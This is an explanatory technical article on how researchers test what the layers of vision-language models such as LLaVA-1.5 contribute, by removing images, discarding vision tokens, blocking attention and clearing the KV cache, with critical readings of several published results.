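# Testing what the layers of vision-language models do by removing, masking, skipping and swapping

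## Vision-language models and the logic of a layer intervention

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about a picture. In a common design, one network turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A language model then passes those vectors, together with the words of the question, through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different learned weights.

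To find out what a layer contributes, researchers run the model on an image and a question, run it again with something changed in chosen layers, and compare the results. They may remove the image, block information from passing from the image to the words, let the image vectors skip some layers, or swap in vectors from another image. These tests can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same layers of the same model matter for vision, because each change disturbs the computation differently. Understanding those differences requires knowing the computation in some detail.

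### From picture to vision tokens

Many layer experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It has three parts. The image encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The language model is Vicuna-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA adapted for conversation. The connector between them is a small two-layer network.

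The encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 24 rows of 24 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector for each of the 576 patches. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and the language model has 32. "Layer" on its own means one of the language model's 32. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sleeve already carries some information about the rest of the image when it reaches the language model.

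The connector then converts each of the 576 vectors to the length of a word embedding, the vector that the language model uses to represent a word or part of a word. The resulting vectors are the vision tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls them "visual words", which the language model handles as extra context without any change to its architecture. Other VLMs cut the image into more tiles or bring it in through separate layers.

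*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two stages of training. The first used 558,000 image–text pairs and changed only the connector. The second used 665,000 instruction examples and changed the connector and the language model. The encoder stayed fixed throughout. The language model's 32 layers had therefore learned to process text long before they received vision tokens, and we cannot assume that every layer does something useful with these tokens.

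### What happens in a layer

The input sequence consists of a short opening text, the 576 vision tokens and the question. At every layer each token has a hidden state, a vector that stands for that token at that depth. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update of token $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

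where $a$ is the output of the attention block and $f$ the output of a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP. The first term is the residual connection: the layer adds to the old state and does not overwrite it. If an experimenter drops both additions, the token still has a usable state, the one it brought from the layer below. This is why a model can survive the loss of a layer at all.

The MLP works on each token separately. Attention is the only place where information passes from one position to another, so everything the answer owes to the image must go through it. Each token produces a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

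$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im})}$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. This function is the softmax. It makes the weights of each token positive or zero and forces them to sum to 1. Token $i$ then receives the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Vicuna-7B does this 32 times in parallel in every layer, in units called heads, and adds up their outputs after a further linear map.

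The term $M$ is the causal mask, which is minus infinity where $j$ comes after $i$ in the sequence and zero elsewhere. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a token gives no weight to anything that follows it. In LLaVA the image precedes the question, so the question tokens can attend to the vision tokens but not the reverse, and the vision tokens have the same hidden states whatever the user asks. The first word of the answer comes from the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt. Image information can reach that position directly, or it can first enter the question tokens and move from them in a later layer. Whatever layer 32 adds to the vision tokens has no effect on the answer, because no later layer attends to them.

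Vicuna encodes token order by rotating each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position number, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The image occupies 576 positions. An experimenter who deletes it can either renumber the remaining tokens, which moves the question 576 positions closer to the opening text, or keep the old numbers and leave a gap. Both methods remove the image, but they give the model slightly different inputs.

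The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the keys and values of every token at every layer in the KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to the stored keys and values, including those of the image. An intervention can act on the prompt pass, on generation, or on both. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) left the prompt pass unchanged and removed the vision tokens from the cache of all 32 layers before generation. Accuracy on GQA, a benchmark with answers of a word or a short phrase, fell from 62.0 to 61.7 percent. The score on MM-Vet, which tests natural conversation about images, fell from 31.2 to 26.1. For a one-word answer, the model does nearly all the computation before generation begins, so a study that uses only such answers will find that removing the cached image makes almost no difference.

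### Four choices that define an intervention

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model receives a photograph of a man, a question about the colour of his shirt and a request to answer in a single word or phrase. The model answers "Yellow." To test how the layers produced this answer, a researcher must choose a target, the layers to intervene on, a replacement and a score.

An intervention can target a set of tokens or a set of attention links, which the literature calls edges. An experimenter might alter the hidden states of all 576 vision tokens, or only of those that cover the shirt. Alternatively, the experimenter could leave those hidden states as they are and cut the edges along which question tokens attend to them. Cutting only the edges from the last position to the image is a much narrower test, because image information can still reach the last position through the question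 tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed the edge-cutting method on text-only models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They point out that cutting edges shows where information moves, whereas restoring hidden states in a corrupted run shows where it is located.

Some papers number the 32 layers from 0 to 31, and others from 1 to 32. Palacios and colleagues use both conventions in the same paper. A discrepancy of one layer between two studies may therefore be only a difference in numbering.

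Every intervention puts something in place of what it removes, even when the experimenter did not choose the replacement. Attention knockout, for example, blocks the edges from the question to the image by setting the corresponding entries of $M$ to minus infinity. The image weights become zero, but the softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to 1, so a question token that had given half its attention to the image now gives the text twice as much weight. The blocked run therefore has inflated text content as well as missing image content, and the experimenter cannot separate their effects from the score alone. When the vision tokens skip a layer, the replacement is their own hidden states from before that layer. In ablation, it is zero or an average over many inputs. In patching, it is the hidden states from another photograph. If that photograph shows a man in a blue shirt, the experimenter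 can check whether the answer becomes "Blue" as well as whether "Yellow" becomes less likely.

To score an intervention, Zhang and colleagues record the probability $p_1$ of the answer in the normal run and its probability $p_2$ after the intervention, and report $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$ as a percentage. If "Yellow" drops from 0.80 to 0.45, the result is −44 percent. A benchmark that counts right answers might show no change, since a word with probability 0.45 can easily still be the most likely one. Probability is the more sensitive measure, and perhaps sometimes too sensitive, because it also records changes that would never alter what a user sees. Zhang and colleagues analyse only questions that the model originally answers correctly, so their results cannot show an intervention turning wrong answers into right ones.

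A complete specification for the shirt example would state that question tokens cannot attend to vision tokens in layers 1 to 8, that the remaining attention weights are rescaled, and that the outcome is the relative change in the probability of "Yellow". This tests whether the question needs access to the image in those layers. A second intervention could use the same layers and score but let the question attend to the vision tokens, whose initial states are carried unchanged through layers 1 to 8. That would test whether the image needs processing in those layers. The name of a method does not always show which intervention was used. In the layer skipping of Palacios and colleagues, the vision tokens bypass the layers, and the text also cannot attend to them there.

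### Sweeps and the normalised score

Each intervention tests one set of layers. To compare layers, researchers repeat the intervention at different depths and plot its effect as a curve, called the layer profile. A single-layer sweep changes one layer at a time. A sliding-window sweep changes several neighbouring layers at once and moves the window up through the model. A cumulative sweep starts at one end of the model and adds a layer at each step until it covers every layer.

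For the vertical axis, Palacios and colleagues use a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score after the change} - \text{score without the image}}{\text{score of the intact model} - \text{score without the image}}$$

The score is 1 for the intact model and 0 for the model without the image. Zero is set at the accuracy without the image because a model can guess many answers from the question alone. In their measurements, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 61.9 percent of GQA questions correctly with the image and 39.1 percent without it. An intervention that lowers accuracy to 50.5 percent therefore removes half of the gain from the image, though raw accuracy falls by less than a fifth. A score below 0 means the intervention lowered accuracy more than removing the image would, so it must have damaged something besides the use of the image. Such damage may also be present when the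 score is above 0.

The normalised score is less stable when its denominator, the gap between accuracy with and without the image, is small. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the same model gets 67.8 percent with the image and 64.3 percent without, so a shift of one percentage point in accuracy moves the score by 0.29. On GQA the same shift moves it by 0.04. This model has gaps of more than 20 points on all six benchmarks behind the layer profiles of Palacios and colleagues, so the average across them is fairly safe from this problem.

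An invented example shows how much the result depends on the sweep. Suppose a VLM has eight layers, numbered from 1, and layers 3, 4 and 5 all pass the colour of the shirt from the vision tokens to the question tokens. Any two of them do this almost as well as all three and give a normalised score of 0.95. One alone gives 0.60. With none, the model does about as well as it would without the image. Suppose we then block attention from the question to the image in three ways.

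| Layer ℓ | Block layer ℓ only | Block ℓ and its two neighbours | Block layers 1 to ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All the columns describe the same model. The single-layer sweep is almost flat, which could suggest that no layer matters much. The window sweep drops sharply around layer 4, and the drop extends to layers 2 and 6, even though those layers do nothing for the image. The cumulative curve falls steeply and stays at its minimum through layer 8. Layers 6 to 8 also do nothing for the image, and the curve is low there because earlier layers are already blocked. Blocking layer 5 lowers the score by 0.05 when the other layers are open and by 0.60 when layers 1 to 4 are already blocked,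 so its importance depends on the state of the other layers. Running the cumulative sweep from the top down as well, as Fan and colleagues do, helps to bracket the layers that matter. Here the descending curve would reach zero at layer 3 and the ascending one at layer 5.

Real models behave like this too. Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the words that state a relation (such as "is owned by") in GPT-2, a text-only model. Blocking it across a window of several layers cut the probability of the right answer considerably, while blocking it in a single layer made no significant difference. They tentatively suggest that several layers share the processing. Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 layers on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers. Narrow windows gave two separate dips in the early part of the model, and as the windows widened, the dips deepened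 and gradually merged into one. The number of stages a reader counts in such a curve therefore depends partly on the width of the window, and wide windows will show large effects almost anywhere because they disrupt more of the computation.

The layer number on the horizontal axis can mark the middle of a window or its start. Zhang and colleagues centre their attention windows on the layer they plot, but in a separate experiment that sets the outputs of attention or of the MLP to zero, the window begins at that layer and extends eight layers upward. In the invented model, plotting a three-layer window by its first layer would put the bottom of the valley at layer 3 instead of layer 4.

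### Presence and use

An ordinary run of a model already produces all its attention weights and hidden states, so reading them takes less work than intervening on a layer. Such readings show that something is present in the model, but not whether the answer depends on it.

A large attention weight does not always mean that a model relies on a token. Fan and colleagues found that in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same vision tokens drew the most attention whatever the question was. When they masked the 10 percent of vision tokens with the highest weights in the first two layers, GQA accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent. An attention weight sets how much of a value vector a token receives, but the vector may carry little information, as with the tokens called attention sinks, or later layers may not use it. In layers 9 to 15, masking the most attended 10 percent lowered accuracy from 61.95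 to 54.09 percent, while masking the least attended 10 percent left it at 61.93. High weights in these middle layers therefore do go with use, but Fan and colleagues could distinguish this case from the early layers only by masking.

Decoding hidden states has a similar limitation. The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, applies the output step normally used after the last layer, and lists the most likely words. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover the answer from the same state. Palacios and colleagues applied both to LLaVA-1.5-7B on multiple-choice questions. The probe came close to the full model's accuracy at around layer 14, whereas the logit lens's accuracy rose only later, so the two methods gave different results for when the answer appears in the same hidden states. Geva and colleagues, who use the logit lens themselves, concede that it only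 approximates what a hidden state encodes. A better decoder would approximate it more closely, but would still not show that any later layer uses the decoded information. Testing that requires changing the state at layer 14 and checking whether the answer changes.

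## Removing the image or discarding its tokens partway

Running the model without its image is the most direct way to test whether an answer depends on the picture. The accuracy of that run is also the zero point of the normalised score, so every layer profile on that scale depends on it. Experimenters remove the image in different ways. Some send the model only the text, while others replace the image with a grey, black or white rectangle, random noise, or a photograph unrelated to the question.

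### Stand-ins for a missing image

A text-only prompt contains no vision tokens, but the question still carries information about the picture. "What colour is the man's shirt?" implies that there is a man wearing a shirt, and a model can answer with a common shirt colour. The prompt is also 576 tokens shorter in LLaVA-1.5, which changes how the question tokens spread their attention and can change their position numbers. Some models may not answer at all, perhaps because their training contained few questions about a missing picture.

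A grey rectangle keeps the number and positions of the vision tokens the same, but it is still a picture, and it shows no man. The model may answer that there is no shirt instead of guessing the shirt's colour. A black rectangle has the same drawback and can also pass for a photograph taken in the dark. Noise is unlike the photographs the encoder was trained on, so it is hard to predict what its vision tokens will resemble. An unrelated photograph produces ordinary vision tokens, but if it shows a man in a blue shirt, the model has a good reason to answer "Blue". The score then reflects both the loss of the right evidence and the effect of the wrong evidence.

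In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open VLMs for the size of everyday objects in centimetres and counted an answer as right if it was within 10 percent of the true value. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models on 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object, such as chairs, cups and laptops.

| Model | With the image | Grey image | Text only |
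|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.9 | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.1 | no usable result | 19.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 21.4 | 28.1 | no answers |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.9 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.6 | 1.2 | 30.3 |

A model can do well on this task by knowing how large a chair usually is, so text-only accuracy is high. The grey image nearly eliminated this knowledge in the two largest Qwen models, or at least kept most of it out of their answers. Suppose an intervention on some layers of Qwen3.5-397B lowered accuracy to 37 percent. The normalised score would be 0.50 with the text-only run as zero but 0.84 with the grey-image run as zero, which would make the same layers look much less important.

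Molmo-7B-D returned an empty answer to every question that came without an image. Counting those answers as wrong would set the baseline at 0 percent and credit the image with correct answers the model could have guessed from the question. Meivar and colleagues therefore used the grey image for this model, but Molmo did better with grey than with the real photographs, so the denominator of its normalised score would be negative. LLaVA-v1.6 failed with a grey image instead, producing a usable number for only one of 331 questions in a second test set of cluttered scenes. No stand-in worked for all 12 models. Meivar and colleagues treat text-only input as the main baseline wherever a model answers it, which seems sensible for layer studies too.

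They also tested misleading evidence on the cluttered scenes. Qwen3-VL-235B got 33.0 percent right when everything was grey except the object the question asked about. When a different object from the same scene was visible instead, it got 11.1 percent, below the 20.8 percent it got from text alone. All 12 models scored lower with the wrong object than with a random rectangle of the scene as large as the right one. An unrelated image can therefore push accuracy below what the model would get by guessing without the image, and an intervention could get a positive normalised score even if the model no longer used the real image at all.

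A blank image can likewise act as evidence that something is absent. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) use one this way in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, swapping in states from a blank canvas and counting how often the model then answers "No" when asked whether an object is present.

Experimenters can also remove part of the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a set-up that deletes a random 25, 50 or 75 percent of the vision tokens just before they enter the language model. The share of image information lost is probably smaller than the share of tokens deleted, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches.

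### Discarding from a chosen layer onward

Removing the image at the input takes it away from every layer at once. To find out how far into the model the vision tokens are needed, researchers use token discarding, which deletes them just before layer $k$. Layers 1 to $k-1$ run normally, and layers $k$ to 32 process only the text tokens. If the model still answers well, its text tokens took up the necessary image information before layer $k$ and carried it to the later layers in their own hidden states.

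If the text tokens keep their original position numbers, discarding the vision tokens before layer $k$ gives the same answer as blocking all attention from text to vision tokens in layers $k$ to 32. A deleted token and a token with an attention score of minus infinity both contribute nothing to the softmax, and a vision token that no text token attends to can no longer influence the answer. Lowering $k$ therefore blocks attention in more layers, starting from the top of the model.

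The method has a history in work on speed. In *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimate the cost of a layer as

$$2s^2h + 12sh^2$$

where $s$ is the number of tokens and $h$ the length of a hidden state, 4,096 in Vicuna-7B. For a prompt with 576 vision tokens and 74 text tokens, deleting the vision tokens cuts the cost of a layer by about 89 percent. Doing so in half the layers saves about 44 percent of the language model's work on the prompt, which fits the saving of over 40 percent that Lin and colleagues report.

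The researchers had noticed that in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA, the 576 vision tokens received about 5 percent of the attention, while 35 tokens of opening text received 80 percent or more. Attention weights alone do not show whether a model uses the tokens, so they tested whether the later layers need them on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1866.10 normally and 1872.43 when they removed the vision tokens from the last 16 of its 32 layers. It scored 970.89 with no image, and 845.39 with a white image whose tokens were removed after the first 16 layers.

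Lin and colleagues conclude that the information has moved into the text tokens by layer 16, and that vision tokens are unnecessary in the deep layers. The first conclusion is convincing for MME, and it fits the white image result, since the image's effect persisted after its tokens were discarded. Lin and colleagues also take the score of 970.89 as evidence that the model can answer certain questions from text alone. This is doubtful, because random guessing would score higher. Each of MME's 14 subtests adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so guessing would give 50 plus 25 points on each, or 1,050 in total.

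Lin and colleagues chose the withdrawal layer separately for each task instead of always using layer 16. They ran the model on a small sample of the target data and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much withdrawal changed its output probabilities. They tried each layer from the fifth upward and took the first where the divergence fell below a threshold. They expected harder tasks to need vision tokens through more layers.

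### Discarding compared with skipping one layer

Preserving accuracy on GQA requires keeping the vision tokens for more layers than on MME. When Fan and colleagues discarded the vision tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B from layer 20 onward, GQA accuracy fell from 61.95 to 59.13 percent. When they discarded them from layer 26 onward, it fell only to 61.91 percent. When they instead kept the tokens and skipped visual processing in a single layer, accuracy was 61.66 percent for layer 20 and 61.40 percent for layer 26.

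Fan and colleagues take these figures to suggest that the model's dependence on vision is discontinuous, because layer 20 makes little use of the image while some later layers depend on it. They think that by layer 26 the text tokens already contain the relevant visual information, and the vision tokens begin to add noise or redundancy. Much of this interpretation rests on differences of about half a percentage point.

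Their failure analysis allows a rough estimate of the noise in such differences. On about 12,000 GQA questions, their complete pruning method turned 234 wrong answers into right ones and 325 right answers into wrong ones. If each of these 559 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have had a standard deviation of about 24 questions, or 0.2 percentage points. Skipping visual processing in one layer presumably changes fewer answers than the complete method, so 0.2 points is a cautious estimate of the noise for a single layer too.

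By that estimate, the 2.82-point loss from discarding the image tokens at layer 20 is far too large to be due to chance. The 0.55-point loss from skipping layer 26 amounts to about 66 questions and is probably real. The 0.29-point loss from skipping layer 20 could be due to chance, and the 0.04-point loss from discarding the tokens at layer 26 amounts to about five questions.

The figures do not fully support this interpretation. If intact vision tokens added harmful noise after layer 26, discarding them should have raised accuracy, and it did not. Skipping layer 26, by contrast, presumably sends the vision tokens into layer 27 without the update that layer 27 normally receives, and this mismatch could itself cause the small loss. The figures for layer 20 do not require a discontinuity either, because layers 20 to 25 may share the work, like layers 3 to 5 of the invented eight-layer model.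 To show that layer 20 differs from its neighbours, Fan and colleagues would need single-layer results for the neighbours too. The comparison does support the conclusion that the model uses the image for GQA answers somewhere in layers 20 to 25 and hardly at all from layer 26 onward.

### Reading text depends on later layers

Shi and colleagues removed vision tokens from a growing number of final layers in four models and tested each model on nine benchmarks. The table shows results for two of the models on five of the benchmarks. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, CV-Bench tests counting and spatial judgement, TextVQA tests reading text in photographs, and ChartQA tests answering questions about charts.

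| Model and layers without vision tokens | ScienceQA | POPE | CV-Bench | TextVQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers), none | 87.2 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| last 4 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| last 8 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| last 12 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| last 18 | 77.3 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers), none | 68.8 | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 | 22.0 |
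| last 8 | 68.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| last 16 | 68.7 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 | 15.9 |
| last 20 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| last 24 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |

When vision tokens are removed from its last 8 layers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognises objects as well as before but can hardly read text. Most of the loss on TextVQA appears when removal is extended from the last 4 layers to the last 8, so the model needs its vision tokens somewhere in layers 21 to 24, counting from 1, to read text. In the swapping experiments of Shi and colleagues, the effect on reading text also peaks in this region.

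The LLaVA rows show that the conclusion Lin and colleagues drew from MME, which uses yes-or-no questions, does not hold for reading text in images. In this study, removing vision tokens from the last 16 layers of the same model again barely changed its MME score (1457.3 against 1455.9, on a version of the score with a lower maximum), but its TextVQA score dropped from 47.2 to 18.1 percent.

Shi and colleagues infer a fixed order in which reading text fails first, followed by spatial judgement and then object recognition. Results from all four models support the first step, but the rest of the order is less regular. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, removing vision tokens from the last 24 of 40 layers cut the object recognition score (POPE) from 85.9 to 11.5, while the spatial score (CV-Bench) moved only from 53.0 to 52.2. CV-Bench results also varied by question type. In the Qwen models,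 accuracy on counting and depth questions fell towards chance as more layers lost their vision tokens, but accuracy on distance and relation questions held up better. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models answer many of the distance and relation questions from language habits.

They also report that some tasks improve when layers lose their vision tokens, with a gain of up to 1.8 points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions. This is weak evidence, because 1.8 points is only about 16 questions on the usual 900-question validation set, and each model's gain is the best of several settings, without error bars. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the gain is 0.1 points, or about one question.

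### Discarding during the prompt pass or only from the cache

Shi and colleagues describe their framework as changing entries of the KV cache during decoding (while the model generates its answer). Their formula makes the answer independent of the vision tokens of layer $k$ and above, but leaves unclear whether those tokens are already absent when the model processes the prompt. Removing them during prompt processing tests something very different from removing them only during decoding.

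Deleting the image tokens after the prompt pass is too late to change the first token of the answer, so it cannot change a "Yes" or "No" answer. It also leaves the question's cached keys and values intact, including any information the question tokens took from the image.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the removal must have reached the computation of the first answer token, because POPE answers are a single "Yes" or "No" and the POPE score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 86.1 to 37.1 with 18 layers affected. A deletion made only after the prompt was processed cannot explain this drop. It is unclear whether all question tokens lost access to the image in those layers or only the last position did, which could happen if the program processed the final prompt token separately with a modified cache. The result would show that reading text requires some text token to attend to the image in late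 layers if all question tokens lost access, but only that the last position must do so if the others kept it.

The low POPE scores, 37.1 and 11.5, raise another doubt. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "Yes", so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent, well above both. Shi and colleagues say they use standard accuracy metrics, but they may have used the F1 score, which is common for POPE and falls to zero for a model that always answers "No". The models may also have stopped giving usable answers. In either case, the fall shows that the models' behaviour changed greatly, but not how much their object recognition declined.

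Fan and colleagues also cleared the image from the cache in selected ranges of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving the prompt pass intact. On GQA, which has short answers, this made as little difference as clearing the image from the whole cache, and accuracy stayed at 61.8 or 61.9 percent.

MM-Vet is a better test because its answers are longer. The intact model scored 31.2. Removing the cached vision tokens from layers 26 to 32 gave 31.1, and removing them from layers 9 to 15 gave 28.3. Removing them from layers 1 to 8 raised the score to 33.8, which Fan and colleagues take as further evidence that the model does not use visual information from its early layers. But MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the 2.6-point gain may well be chance. Their detailed breakdown also gives 29.2 instead of 28.3 for the middle layers, a difference about a third as large as the drop they report there, and numbers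 the layers from 0 instead of 1.

The clearest result is still the fall in the overall score to 26.1 when the vision tokens are removed from all layers. Scores fell most for reading text, from 23.9 to 13.5, and less for recognition, from 36.1 to 33.1. A plausible explanation is that the question tokens can store the general content of the image but not the exact spelling of a sign, so the model has to use the vision tokens again as it writes each word.

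### Longer answers need the image for longer

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) compared short and long answers on the same images from BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, using models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. For each cut layer they tested, they deleted all vision tokens above it. Their cut layer is the last one that still has vision tokens, whereas the withdrawal layer of Lin and colleagues is the first one without them. They kept the text tokens' position numbers and also deleted the vision tokens from the cache above the cut layer, so each generated word could attend to the image only up to that layer.

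The models then answered a multiple-choice question with one token, gave the option's number and text, or wrote a caption. Accuracy on the one-token answers declined gradually as the vision tokens were removed at earlier layers. Answers that included the option's text were much more sensitive to early removal, and captions came close to those of the full model only when the vision tokens stayed until the later layers. LLaVA recovered the most as the tokens were removed later, and InternVL the least.

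Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated use of the image. A one-token answer requires a single decision, while a caption may require the model to use the image again for each word. This explanation agrees with the cache results on MM-Vet, but the scoring probably exaggerates the difference. A multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option remains the most likely one. A caption score based on wording can fall because the model describes the same scene in different words.

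A separate experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows that later layers can need the vision tokens even if they barely change them. They combined the hidden states of vision tokens from an earlier layer with text states from a later one, then let the model continue. Captions kept nearly the same meaning, with a similarity close to 1, even when the two layers were far apart. The same substitution for text tokens did clear damage. Deleting the vision tokens also harmed captions, so the model still needed to attend to them, although versions from an earlier layer were good enough. The substitution alone could not have established this need, because the text tokens at late layers might already contain everything the caption requires, in which case changing the vision tokens would make little difference.

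Written reasoning did not make up for lost vision tokens. On M3CoT, a set of multimodal reasoning problems, Ghosh and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B either answer directly or first write a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning. When the vision tokens were discarded early, answering directly was more accurate. The caption differed most from what the intact model wrote, the reasoning less, and the summary least. The final answer was sometimes right even when the intermediate text was poor.

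How late a model needs its vision tokens also depends on its training. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the vision tokens cut off partway, to reproduce the outputs of the intact models. Captioning performance recovered substantially at most cut layers. Recovery was much smaller on ChartQA without answer options, and remained incomplete when the cut was early. Part of this gap may again come from scoring, since a chart answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. The captioning results show that the same network can learn to pick up the information earlier, so a sharp fall in performance after discarding the tokens can reflect where the trained model happens to pick it up.

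## Blocking attention to vision tokens

Discarding vision tokens partway through the model stops all text tokens from attending to the image in every later layer. Attention knockout blocks only chosen connections in chosen layers. For example, it can stop the question tokens from attending to the image while the last position still does. Geva and colleagues developed the method on text-only models in 2023. In October and November 2024, three groups published knockout experiments on VLMs. Two of them disagree about whether the last position takes information directly from the image or gets it from the question tokens.

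### The algorithm

For one question and one set of layers, the procedure has six steps.

1. Run the model normally and record its answer, with the probability of that answer if it is a single word.
2. Choose a source set S, usually some or all of the vision tokens, and a target set T, the tokens that will lose access to S.
3. Choose the layers.
4. In every head of those layers, add minus infinity to each attention score between a token in T and a token in S.
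5. Apply the softmax as usual, which sets the blocked weights to zero and renormalises the rest.
6. Continue the run from the changed states, and compare the new answer or its probability with the recorded one.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write step 4 as a second mask, which they add to the causal mask:

$$M^{\text{ko}}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

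Here $i$ is the token that attends and $j$ the token it attends to. Zhang and colleagues describe the intervention correctly in words, but their printed formula swaps the two sets. Taken literally, the formula stops image tokens from attending to question tokens. The causal mask already does this, so the intervention would change nothing.

According to *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), blocking attention to the vision tokens leaves them in the sequence and preserves any keys and values the model stored before the intervention. If the block starts in the middle of an answer, the words already written still contain any information they drew from the image, and later words can attend to them.

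Geva and colleagues first used the method on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each. They blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, in earlier layers. They concluded that the last position takes in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

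They also describe a weakness they call information leakage. If the experimenter blocks an edge only in layer 20, information may already have passed along that edge in layer 15, and the residual connection then carries the information upward. Blocking the edge across a range of layers (a window) reduces the problem, but information can still pass along the edge in the layers before and after the window. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockout to models that control robots, uses windows for the same reason.

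### Which edges to cut

In the table below, arrows show the direction information travels, which is opposite to the direction of attention. For example, cutting image → question prevents question tokens from attending to vision tokens. Each cut is assumed to cover all layers.

| Cut | Paths from the image to the answer that stay open |
|---|---|
| image → last position | image → question → last position |
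| image → question | image → last position |
| question → last position | image → last position |
| image → question and image → last position | none, if these two groups include every prompt token after the image |
| image → generated tokens | image → question → generated tokens |
| one object's vision tokens → last position | object → question → last position; object → other vision tokens → last position |
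| rest of the image → bottom row of vision tokens | image → question → last position; image → last position |

The condition in the fourth row is easy to overlook. Chat models insert a few fixed tokens between the question and the answer, such as a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the experimenter puts these tokens in neither group, they can carry information from the image to the last position. *VLA-Trace* treats such structural tokens as a separate group.

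Cutting the question → last position edge differs from the other cuts because it blocks the question itself as well as any image information the question tokens have picked up. A model that cannot access the question will do badly even if those tokens contain no image information.

When only some vision tokens are blocked from the text, some of their information can still reach it through the other vision tokens. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) uses this to distinguish knockout from token removal. It blocks selected vision tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B from the text but lets the remaining vision tokens attend to them. Blocking the 10 percent of vision tokens that scored highest on a measure based on attention between image and text cut performance on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, by more than half, so the indirect path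 evidently did not make up for their loss. Blocking 90 percent of the tokens, starting from the lowest scores, left performance stable.

### Descriptions without direct access to the image

Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, a model whose language model has 80 layers, to describe 80 everyday photographs. They then repeated the request with different edges cut. GPT-4 listed the objects in the normal description and in the one from the blocked run, and matched the two lists. Precision $P$ is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the normal one. Recall $R$ is the share of objects in the normal description that appear in the new one. The score combines them:

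$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In practice the top score is about 0.8 instead of 1, because what counts as an object is ambiguous. Human raters agreed with GPT-4 in 95.7 percent of checks on whether a description contained a given object.

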